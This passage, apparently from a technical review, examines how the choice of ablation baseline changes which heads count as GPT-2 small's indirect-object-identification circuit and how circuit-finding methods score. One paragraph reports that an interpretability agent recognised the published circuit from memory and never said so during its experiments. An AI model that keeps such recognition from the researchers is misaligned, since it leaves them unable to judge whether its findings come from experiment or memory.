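In the experiments described earlier, Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2 with noise or the other person's name, then restored one head at a time to its normal output at every token position. Restoring a head measures how much of the damage it can repair alone, whereas knocking it out tests whether the model needs it. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

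| Change to S2 | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Other name | Probability of IO | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Other name | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability of IO | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
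| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

When the baseline is the other name, the same five helpful heads pass the threshold under every measure. With the noise baseline, each measure gives a different list, and heads 8.10 and 9.9 pass only when the measure is logit difference. Duplicate Token head 3.0 passes only with the noise baseline.

Some of these differences probably arise because noise disrupts the Name Movers. On normal sentences, they put 58 percent of their attention on the IO name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced S2 with the IO name, the Name Movers attended just as selectively, but to S1. With noise, they put 26 percent of their attention on IO and 21 percent on S1. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads brought the logit difference back to 104 percent of normal after a name replacement, but only to 49 percent after noise. If the Name Movers can't make full use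 of the right signal, restoring head 8.10 alone will also have less effect.

Head 11.10 is missing from the second row because it scored −0.022, which did not reach the harmful-head threshold of −0.027. After the name replacement, the model assigns the original IO name a probability of only 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than that. With noise, the probability starts at 0.13, so a harmful head can lower it by more.

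The choice of which tokens to corrupt matters even more. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO instead of S2, they detected all three Name Movers with most combinations of corruption and measure, but no S-Inhibition heads with any of them. This makes sense if S-Inhibition heads mainly steer attention. Restoring their output would then point the Name Movers to the position where "Mary" was, which now holds another name.

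Of the 26 published heads, 11 passed the threshold in at least one of these experiments, and no head from outside the list did. None of the eight backup heads or two Previous Token heads passed. Zhang and Nanda conclude that their method alone would not have found the full circuit. The experiments support the core of the list but provide no evidence either way about dormant heads.

### How ACDC builds a list

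ACDC, the search algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, ablates edges one after another and never restores an edge it has decided to remove. The steps are:

1. Start with the complete graph of the model, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go to the output and consider each edge that leads into it. Replace the activation on that edge with its value on a corrupted sentence, or with zero.
3. Compare the new predictions with the full model's. If the KL divergence rises by less than τ, leave the replacement in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore the edge.
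4. Move one component back and do the same with its incoming edges, until the search reaches the input.

If G is the full model and H is what remains of it, the test for removing an edge e is

KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

Because removals accumulate, the replacement value affects the tests of later edges as well as the current one. Near the end of the run, most edges carry replacement values, and the algorithm tests each remaining edge with those values in place.

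This procedure can miss redundant heads. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and x and y are the outputs of two heads. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1. When both do, setting x to zero doesn't change the result, so ACDC removes x's edge. Setting y to zero as well would change the result to 0, so ACDC keeps y's edge. If ACDC tested y first, it would keep x's edge instead.

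For GPT-2 small, ACDC tests later layers first and starts with the highest-numbered head in each layer. Among the edges into the output, it therefore tests six of the eight Backup Name Movers before it reaches a Name Mover. The Name Movers are still intact at that point, so most of the backups should look unimportant. Removing a Name Mover's edge to the output doesn't activate the backups either, because they still receive that Name Mover's normal output. A search like this will tend to miss the backups even if it works as intended.

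### ABC activations and zeros

Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC could recover the published circuit, using their 1,041-edge version as the answer key. They compared it with two older methods. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that blends each component's normal activation with its replacement, and the training rewards both accuracy and a small circuit. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each component:

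importance = average of |(a(x) − ã) · ∇F|

Here a(x) is the component's activation, ã is its replacement, and ∇F is the gradient of the target measure F with respect to a. The table gives the AUC for classifying edges as inside or outside the circuit. The target is what each method is designed to preserve or optimise.

| Method | KL target, ABC | KL target, zeros | Logit difference target, ABC | Logit difference target, zeros |
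|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.447 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.707 | 0.393 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.836 |

With the KL target, ACDC and subnetwork probing recover the circuit fairly well when the baseline is ABC activations, but only about as well as a random ranking when it is zeros. Changing the target can lower the score almost as much, since ACDC scores only 0.589 with ABC activations when it uses the logit difference. The high score in the first column therefore depends on both the baseline and the target.

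Even a score of 0.869 allows for many wrong edges, because nearly 32,000 edges are outside the answer key. A search that wrongly included 5 percent of them would add about 1,600 edges, more than the whole key contains.

Conmy and colleagues list 16 scores for head importance scoring under each baseline, covering five tasks, and 14 of them are the same under both baselines to three decimal places. One possible reason is that the method calculates its gradients without ever running the model with components removed, so later layers never lose their usual inputs. But the formula should usually give different rankings for zeros and corrupted activations, so the zero setting may not have taken effect in these runs. I would not treat these scores as evidence that gradient methods are robust to the baseline.

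### Nine heads, or many more

The threshold τ determines how much of the circuit ACDC finds. With ABC activations, a KL target and τ = 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues obtained a circuit with nine heads, all among the published 26. They report that these heads are sufficient for the task. In one passage of their appendix, they list Previous Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads in this circuit, but in the next they state that it has no Previous Token heads. The circuit contains no Negative Name Movers.

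Lowering τ to 0.00398 gave a circuit of 443 edges, about 1.3 percent of the total. It included Previous Token heads and both Negative Name Movers, but also several heads that are not in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC was run to maximise the logit difference instead, it didn't find the Negative Name Movers at any threshold, as expected, since removing them increases that difference.

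Heads 9.2 and 11.11 are false positives when measured against the published list, but they could also be real members that Wang and colleagues missed. Such omissions are plausible because the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues added 63 head-position pairs and reproduced many more of the model's mistakes. But Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template, so the extra heads might matter only for that sentence structure. Ablating them on all 15 templates would help to settle this.

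### When a different answer is not a mistake

Wang and colleagues used ABC interventions throughout to identify the reference circuit, so the drop in score from 0.869 to 0.539 doesn't prove that zero ablation finds the wrong circuit. Unlike ABC interventions, zero ablation also removes the information that a name comes next, so a search that uses it could correctly include heads that supply this information and still score lower.

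Miller and colleagues show how this happens in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because researchers compiled a short program directly into its weights. The model, called x-proportion, reads a list of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the list a, x, b, x, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

The model has an edge from its input to an attention head in its second layer. This edge carries information about the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions. Suppose an experimenter ablates the edge:

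- With resampling, the replacement comes from another list. Its characters are different, but the third position is still the third position. The head receives everything it needs, the output doesn't change, and the edge is not in the circuit.
- With zeros, the head loses the positions. The output becomes wrong, and the edge is in the circuit.

Both answers are correct descriptions of the same model. They differ over whether working out the position is part of the task.

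Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in their answer key. Against that key, ACDC scored 0.679 with corrupted activations and 1.000 with zeros. Miller and colleagues removed the edge and tested ACDC and edge-based versions of the other two methods with resampling. All three recovered the new key perfectly. The earlier scores were low because a search that used resampling had been compared with a key based on zero ablation. The IOI circuit had the reverse mismatch.

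Changing the reference distribution can restore the edge without zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues note that parts of a circuit that depend only on position disappear unless the corrupted inputs also have randomised position embeddings. Whether an edge counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on what varies in the replacement data. Similarly, a mean taken over IOI prompts would have hidden the heads that signal a repeated name.

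However, a mismatch with the reference circuit probably doesn't fully explain the GPT-2 small results. A different baseline doesn't always produce a very different circuit. The docstring circuit also came from resampling experiments, yet ACDC's score for it fell only from 0.982 to 0.906 when Conmy and colleagues switched to zero ablation with a KL target.

There is also some evidence that zero ablation can produce real errors. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of a small model that continues repeated sequences, so that it could no longer do the task. They then used each algorithm to search the shuffled model for a circuit that would reproduce the original model's behaviour. With zero ablation, both subnetwork probing and head importance scoring improved the match. Subnetwork probing also did so to some extent with corrupted activations. Since the shuffled model had no such circuit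 to find, this result can't come from a mismatched reference circuit.

Separating the two explanations for the IOI circuit would require repeating the original search with zero ablation to produce a second reference list of heads. After checking that these heads reproduce the model's behaviour under zero ablation, an experimenter could score ACDC's zero-ablation results against both lists. If the results matched the new list, most of the fall to 0.539 would come from the mismatch in baselines between ACDC and the original list. If they matched neither list, the problem would be in ACDC's search.

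### The 26 heads as an answer key

Researchers often use the published circuit to check new methods, but Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-made circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and miss more important ones. Miller and colleagues say that overlap with a published circuit can be misleading if its discoverers used a different ablation method. The published circuit is most useful for checking that a method finds the heads with large effects on the intact model, such as 9.9 or 8.6. It is weaker evidence about the backup heads, whose inclusion depends on a particular knockout and cutoff.

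*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) lists 18 heads in six groups for the IOI circuit, while the original list has 26 heads in seven classes. Removing the eight backup heads, which form one class, accounts for the whole difference, so the 2026 list probably omits them. A method that finds head 10.10, one of the backups, would gain credit under the original list and lose it under the shorter one.

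Language models can also reproduce much of the published IOI circuit from memory. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's 2025 model, to run experiments on known circuits and explain what each head does. When they asked the underlying model about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the Name Movers, S-Inhibition heads and Induction heads correctly, but made small mistakes elsewhere. It added head 1.4 and counted 2.2 as both a Duplicate Token and a Previous Token head. During the experiments, the agent never mentioned that it recognised the task.

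To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy dropped substantially once noise made up more than 70 percent of each result, so it was not relying only on memory of the published roles. Still, a system that has memorized those roles can score well on this benchmark without being able to reliably find heads in an unfamiliar circuit.

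Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs neither a published answer nor a replacement activation. They swap weights between two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. They score a grouping from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable heads are within groups than between them. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, while random groupings of the same heads averaged −0.28. This supports Wang and colleagues' classes, but the test only included heads already in the published circuit, so it can't show whether other heads belong in it.

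## Whether there is a correct replacement value

The replacement value affects both the IOI circuit's score and which heads it includes. If one value were correct, researchers could treat the others as approximations or mistakes. Miller and colleagues think the right value depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain. A reader of their online post replied that any question has one correct ablation once it is stated clearly enough. Li and Janson propose a single value for general use, the constant that damages the model least.

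### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation partly determines the task." GPT-2 small has to predict that a name comes next and then which name it is. A researcher may want to explain both steps or only the second, and the IOI sentences alone don't settle which. Zero ablation requires the circuit to do both, while with ABC means it only has to choose between Mary and John. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has also chosen an ablation and a measure. Their clearest example is the compiled x-proportion model, in which one edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

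They think a circuit's description should determine some of the ablation choices. In their view, a researcher who describes a circuit as a set of edges should ablate edges, and one who specifies token positions should ablate by position. These rules settle which activations to replace but not what to replace them with. The question about names distinguishes zeros from ABC means, but not an ABC mean from an ABC resample. Both ABC baselines preserve the information that a name is due, but they produce different scores.

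### Means and resamples as estimates of an average

The reader who replied to the post doubted that anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheaper substitute for resampling. Let x be the test sentence, y the activations of everything outside the circuit on a random corrupted sentence, and f the measured result. The reader compared three quantities:

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean ablation | f(x, E[y]) |
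| Resample ablation with one draw | f(x, y) |
| Average result over all corrupted sentences | E[f(x, y)] |

On this view, researchers want E[f(x, y)], and both standard methods are attempts to approximate it with little computation. Miller and colleagues agreed that a clear question has a correct ablation and said they had meant this. But they defended the mean, because a resample pushes the model towards one particular wrong output. They also pointed out that a single resample takes no more computation than a mean.

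Their objection holds for a single test sentence. Over a large test set, each sentence gets its own random y, so the average of f(x, y) is an unbiased estimate of the average of E[f(x, y)], and its error shrinks as the test set grows. Using the mean can leave an error however many sentences the experimenter uses, because the model is nonlinear and f(x, E[y]) can differ from E[f(x, y)]. Going by Zhang and colleagues' scores for the original 26 heads (0.956 with ABC means, 0.644 with resamples), the mean overestimates the expected score by nearly half.

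However, E[f(x, y)] isn't always the right target. It describes how well the circuit works while the other heads process some other sentence, whereas f(x, E[y]) describes how well it works while they contribute only what their outputs have in common. A researcher who wants to know whether the 26 heads can pick out Mary without interference should use the mean, because f(x, E[y]) is then the target itself rather than an approximation to E[f(x, y)].

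The target also depends on the metric f. As an earlier example showed, resampling can leave the average logit difference unchanged but halve the accuracy. To arrive at a single baseline, a researcher therefore has to specify what information to take as given, what the rest of the model should be doing, and how to measure the result. Specifying all three more or less describes the ablation, which may be why the two sides agreed so easily.

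In the same discussion, the reader suggested studying worst-case behaviour with "pessimal" ablation, which would use the most damaging replacement. Optimal ablation instead uses the least damaging one.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson ask how well the model could do the task without a given component. They measure the damage by the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the ablated model's, averaged over the task sentences. Let M(x) be the intact model's prediction on sentence x, and M(x, a) its prediction when the component outputs a. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with

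a* = argmin over a of E[KL(M(x) ‖ M(x, a))]

The remaining average divergence is the component's ablation gap, Δ. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean over the task sentences and adjust it by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed.

They prove that no replacement that is independent of the test sentence has a smaller gap. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs a. Now suppose the experimenter draws the replacement ã at random, without looking at the test sentence. Whenever the draw happens to be a, the expected loss is g(a), because the draw says nothing about which sentence is being tested. The overall loss is therefore an average of values of g, and an average can't be smaller than the smallest value in it:

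Δ = E[g(ã)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt

Zero and mean ablation are cases where every draw is the same. In resample ablation, the draws are the component's outputs on other sentences.

The proof doesn't cover Wang and colleagues' ablation, because they averaged within each template, which makes the replacement depend on the test sentence's template. Suppose a head always outputs 4 at some position in one template and −4 in another, and later layers depend on both values. The template means reproduce both values exactly, which no single constant can do. A template-specific ABC mean could therefore do less damage than the optimal constant. The same applies to a resample from a matched ABC sentence, which shares the test sentence's template, place and object.

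### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson defend choosing the least damaging value, though this choice might seem to exaggerate the circuit's performance. They distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component normally provides. Spoofing is the harm done by information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the sentence as a different one or give later layers a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training.

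They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and one component that distinguishes them. The model normally gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information were removed, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the replacement comes from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The component provides the same information in both cases, so the whole difference in loss is due to spoofing.

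Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the information a component carries about the test sentence when the replacement is independent of that sentence. If another method produces a larger gap than optimal ablation, Li and Janson therefore attribute the excess to spoofing, where the replacement misleads the model. They acknowledge that the optimal constant can also mislead the model, since a component that always sends strong, exact signals may have no neutral value.

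Optimal ablation is closely related to mean ablation. Suppose later layers simply multiply a head's output by w, and the loss is the squared error. If the head's outputs on the task sentences have mean μ and variance σ², the loss for a constant a is

E[(w·a − w·a(x))²] = w²(a − μ)² + w²σ²

The loss is smallest at a = μ, so the mean is the optimal constant here. Resampling from the same sentences gives a loss of 2w²σ², twice that of the mean, because the replacement adds its own variance to that of the missing output.

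The mean stops being optimal when later layers are nonlinear. If a head outputs +1 or −1 and the only later component that reads it squares the value, the result is always 1, so the sign makes no difference. Mean ablation sets both the output and its square to 0, which makes the head's variation look important. Replacing the output with a constant of 1 or a resampled value leaves the result at 1. Chan and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they objected in *Causal Scrubbing* that a component may never output its own mean.

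In the linear case μ is the mean over the task sentences, which for this circuit is the IOI mean. Wang and colleagues rejected that baseline because it preserves the information that a name is repeated. Optimal ablation has the same drawback, since gradient descent will keep any information that helps on every sentence in the fitting data. In the invented head with the output (2, 1, ±1), the best constant would normally keep the signals that a name is due and that a name is repeated. If all the fitting sentences had the same name order, a constant could also keep the position signal. The researcher still has to decide what to take as given, but now does so by choosing the fitting sentences.

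### Results for single components

Li and Janson measured the gap for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs on the IOI task. They also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. They regard it as the best earlier measure of deletion, because the two sentences share almost all their tokens and the replacement is rarely inconsistent with the rest of the model. For each baseline, the table gives the average gap, the optimal gap relative to the baseline's gap for the median component, and how closely the baseline's ranking of the 156 components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

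| Baseline | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| IOI mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| IOI resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| ABC-style mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson conclude that most of the damage measured by zero, mean and resample ablation is spoofing. For the median component, a better constant leaves only 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap and 17.7% of the resample gap. The ratio of these percentages suggests that the typical resample gap is about 1.9 times the mean gap, close to the factor of two in the linear case. Resampling may therefore look worse than the mean largely because it adds variance.

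The comparison is less favourable to means than it would be with the original procedure, because Li and Janson averaged each token position over all templates, while Wang and colleagues averaged within each template. Suppose two templates are equally common, and the tenth token is a name in the first and a full stop in the second. A head outputs 4 at that token in the first template and 0 in the second, and later layers use the output only in the first. The pooled mean is 2, which is off by 2 in the template where the output matters. Neither the value gradient descent would find, 4, nor a separate mean for each template would do any damage. Some of the spoofing in the table could therefore come from mixing templates, and the 31.7 percent doesn't measure how far the ABC means of Wang and colleagues are from optimal.

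Mixing templates also affects the resample figure. Li and Janson drew the replacement sentence from any template and padded it when it was too short. They observe that resampling did much less damage on another task, Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years such as "from 1812 to 18". All the sentences in that task share one template.

The rank correlations are informative only if counterfactual ablation is a good reference. Zero ablation's low correlation of 0.590 is partly expected, because zeros also remove the information that a name is due, which counterfactual sentences keep. It is also unclear which counterfactual sentences were used. The main text describes random distinct names, which suggests ABC sentences. But in an example in the appendix, Charlie and David are at the store and Charlie gives the bone, so a name still repeats in the same position. Activations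 from such a sentence would preserve the position signal. This would fit the nearly identical results for the IOI mean and the ABC-style mean, though that similarity could have other causes.

Counterfactual ablation has an average gap more than eight times that of optimal ablation, although the two are close for the median component. A few components must account for most of the difference in averages. The first MLP may be one of them, since its output on the other sentence would give later layers the wrong names.

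### Results for whole circuits

Li and Janson tested circuits by ablating edges, and compared the published circuit with circuits found by their own search method, uniform gradient sampling. The method gives each edge a probability of being in the circuit. During training, it keeps some edges, ablates others, and passes a random blend of the original and replacement values along the rest, then uses the gradients to adjust the probabilities. For optimal ablation, it learns the replacement constants at the same time. Each component has one constant, shared across all token positions and all its ablated edges. This gives gradient descent less freedom than a separate constant for each position would.

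At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32 percent lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than the best under mean ablation, and 88 percent lower than the best under resampling. The gap between the published circuit and the searched ones also varied widely with the baseline. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29 percent lower than the published circuit's. Under the other baselines, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the published one and losses 84 to 85 percent lower.

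Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation. Wang and colleagues chose their heads after a careful study of the mechanism, so the published circuit should contain most of the important components. If a baseline makes it look far worse than a smaller circuit, the difference is probably due to spoofing by the components outside the published circuit. Under optimal ablation, the published circuit is close to the best possible for its size, so by the same argument optimal ablation is more accurate.

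Another possible explanation is that optimal ablation tunes both circuits, whereas under the mean, resample and counterfactual baselines only the searched circuit has been tuned to reduce the loss. Wang and colleagues didn't choose their heads to minimise KL divergence, but optimal ablation fits constants to their published circuit as well. This should shrink the difference between the circuits even if the published circuit were missing something important, provided that constants could make up for part of it.

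The argument also depends on the published circuit being nearly right, but the enlarged circuit from Zhang and colleagues suggests that it omits a good deal. Optimal ablation may be less sensitive to such omissions. The 29 percent figure is good evidence that the published edges can perform most of the task when the constants replacing the rest of the model are chosen to help as much as possible, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 small relies on those edges.

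### What fitted constants can supply

Li and Janson considered the objection that gradient descent might find constants that produce the behaviour alone, as fine-tuning could. To test this, they compared circuits found by search with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. If the constants alone produced the behaviour, the random circuits should also perform well.

| Baseline | Average loss of random circuits | Loss of searched circuit |
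|---|---|---|
| IOI mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| IOI resample | 6.527 | 1.779 |
| Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |

Under optimal ablation, random circuits have about 15 times the loss of the searched circuit, so the constants can't turn an arbitrary set of edges into a circuit for the task. They do, however, lower the random circuits' loss by 1.8 compared with mean ablation. The random-circuit results come from only 200 batches of training, compared with 10,000 in the main experiments, but Li and Janson report that further training made little difference in a smaller check.

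GPT-2 small gives the IO name an average probability of 49 percent. Suppose a model made the same prediction for every sentence and spread that 49 percent evenly over 100 possible names. Spreading the probability this way would add about 0.49 × ln 100, or 2.3, to the loss. The random circuits' loss of 2.7 is not much higher. This rough comparison suggests that they may do little more than output a fixed prediction, with the constants raising the probability of names in general.

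The random circuits are an easy test to pass because most of them probably carry very little information from the sentence to the output, and no constant can provide the missing name. The more serious concern is a circuit that has most of the mechanism but lacks one part. A constant might replace that part if the part's output is similar on every sentence, or it might adjust the attention or layer norm of the remaining heads so that they work better than in the intact model.

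An experimenter could test this by removing the S-Inhibition heads from the published circuit and fitting constants only on ABBA sentences. If the loss stayed low on new ABBA sentences but rose sharply on BABA ones, the constants would be supplying the position signal. Fitting on both orders should prevent this shortcut, but not shortcuts that work equally well for both orders.

Constants could also activate parts of the model that are normally dormant. Li and Janson list this as a limitation but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by maintaining many spare mechanisms. The IOI circuit fits that argument poorly, since it contains heads that become important when the Name Movers are gone. Optimal ablation of the Name Movers would favour the constant that makes the best use of these Backup Name Movers. The result would fairly measure how well GPT-2 small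 can manage without its Name Movers, but it would underestimate how much the intact model uses them. Resampling comes closer to testing what Chan and colleagues asked, whether the behaviour depends on which input produced the component's output.

Optimal ablation has a practical advantage on tasks where matched sentences are hard to write. For example, "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" have different lengths, so their activations don't line up. Optimal ablation avoids this problem by using a single constant for all positions. This advantage matters much less for IOI sentences, which line up by design.

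### A benchmark with fixed reference sentences

Researchers can also agree on one baseline by convention, which makes results comparable even if no baseline is correct. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, does this by pairing each test sentence with a fixed counterfactual that supplies the replacement activations. Mueller and colleagues fixed these pairs because they agree with Miller and colleagues that the counterfactual largely defines the task. The benchmark covers four tasks, including IOI, and several models, including GPT-2 small.

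Their IOI counterfactual is called "ABC", but it differs from the one Wang and colleagues used. It replaces only the second mention of the subject:

- Test sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- ABC in the original study: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"
- ABC in the benchmark: "When Mary and John went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"

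The benchmark's version still removes the repetition, but, like the one-word swap described earlier, it changes no activation before the second mention of the subject. Leaving the Previous Token heads out of a circuit therefore has no effect, because they act before that point. With the original ABC sentences, leaving them out removes information the Induction heads use. Two papers could both report "ABC resample ablation" and have different results for these heads, with both results correct.

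Mueller and colleagues also split faithfulness into two scores, because researchers had been using the term for two aims. One score is higher for circuits that perform well on the task, and the other measures how far a circuit's performance is from the model's in either direction. A circuit that recovers 150 percent of the model's logit difference does well on the first and badly on the second. Both scores are averages over circuits that contain between 0.1 and 100 percent of the model's edges.

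For the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues compared replacement values by running edge attribution patching with counterfactual activations, means and optimal constants, then testing all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation. They also ran the search on a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, where they could compare the edges it found with the correct ones.

| Values used in the search | Distance from GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Distance from Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) | AUC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
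|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Random scores for edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The counterfactual search performs best by a wide margin on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected because the search and the test use the same kind of replacement. The last column supports that explanation, since the mean and the optimal constant do slightly better than counterfactual activations when the searches are scored against a known list of edges. The lead on GPT-2 small is therefore mostly evidence that a search should use the same baseline as the test.

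The benchmark tested only a limited form of optimal ablation. Li and Janson fit the constants to each circuit, which would have taken too much compute for the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues instead learned one set of constants in advance and used them in the formula for edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient. That formula treats the rest of the model as linear, but the advantage of an optimal constant over a mean comes largely from nonlinearity, so it is unsurprising that the two performed about equally well.

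### When the baseline makes little difference

Some conclusions hold under more than one baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied whether the same components matter across different examples of a task (consistency) and whether a task's circuit matters more for that task than for others (specificity). They tested six tasks, including IOI, on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, but did not test GPT-2 small.

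Circuits made of heads and whole MLPs were consistent but not specific. Removing one task's circuit hurt accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

Li and Subramani first obtained these results with zero ablation, then repeated them with means over corrupted sentences. The table gives the results for circuits found with EAP-IG, the gradient method mentioned earlier. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is the extra accuracy lost, in percentage points, by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's.

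| Circuit units | Measure | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Necessity | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLPs | Specificity gap | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Neurons | Necessity | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Neurons | Specificity gap | 29.4 | 36.1 |

For circuits of heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit. The main findings therefore don't depend on using zero as the replacement value.

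This agreement is compatible with the large differences on the IOI circuit because the experiments measure different things. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and left the rest of the model running, whereas Wang and colleagues removed everything outside the circuit. Li and Subramani also compared each ablation with another that used the same baseline, so general damage from zeros would partly cancel. They kept each circuit's members fixed when they changed the baseline, so they did not test whether a search with zeros would find the same components as a search with means.

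The method for finding circuits mattered more than the baseline. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and from relevance patching, another gradient-based method, shared on average only 23 percent of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

### What a paper needs to state

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. For an IOI score, this means stating at least the following:

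- **The claim.** Does the circuit have to work out that a name is due, or that a name repeats, or only use this information to choose between two people?
- **The members.** The paper should list the heads or edges and their token positions, and say whether the MLPs keep running. The ablation should match this list.
- **The replacement sentences.** "ABC" is not enough, since it can mean three new names or one. An example pair would remove the doubt. For a mean, the reader also needs the number of sentences and whether the experimenter pooled templates and name orders. For a resample, the reader needs to know whether all the heads took their activations from the same sentence.
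- **The fitting procedure, if there is one.** Optimal constants need a description of the fitting sentences, the loss and the length of training, as well as whether each position has its own constant. The score should come from sentences that played no part in the fitting.
- **The calculation.** A percentage needs a formula, including the order of averaging and division, and some measure of the spread between prompts.
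- **Reference scores.** The intact model, the empty circuit and random circuits of the same size show what a score means under the chosen baseline. A loss of 2.7 sounds like partial success until one knows that a fixed prediction could probably do slightly better.

The original 87 percent result could then be stated this way: "The circuit's average logit difference is 87 percent of the model's when the MLPs run, the 26 heads are left intact at their listed positions, and every other head output is replaced by its mean over about seven ABC sentences per template."
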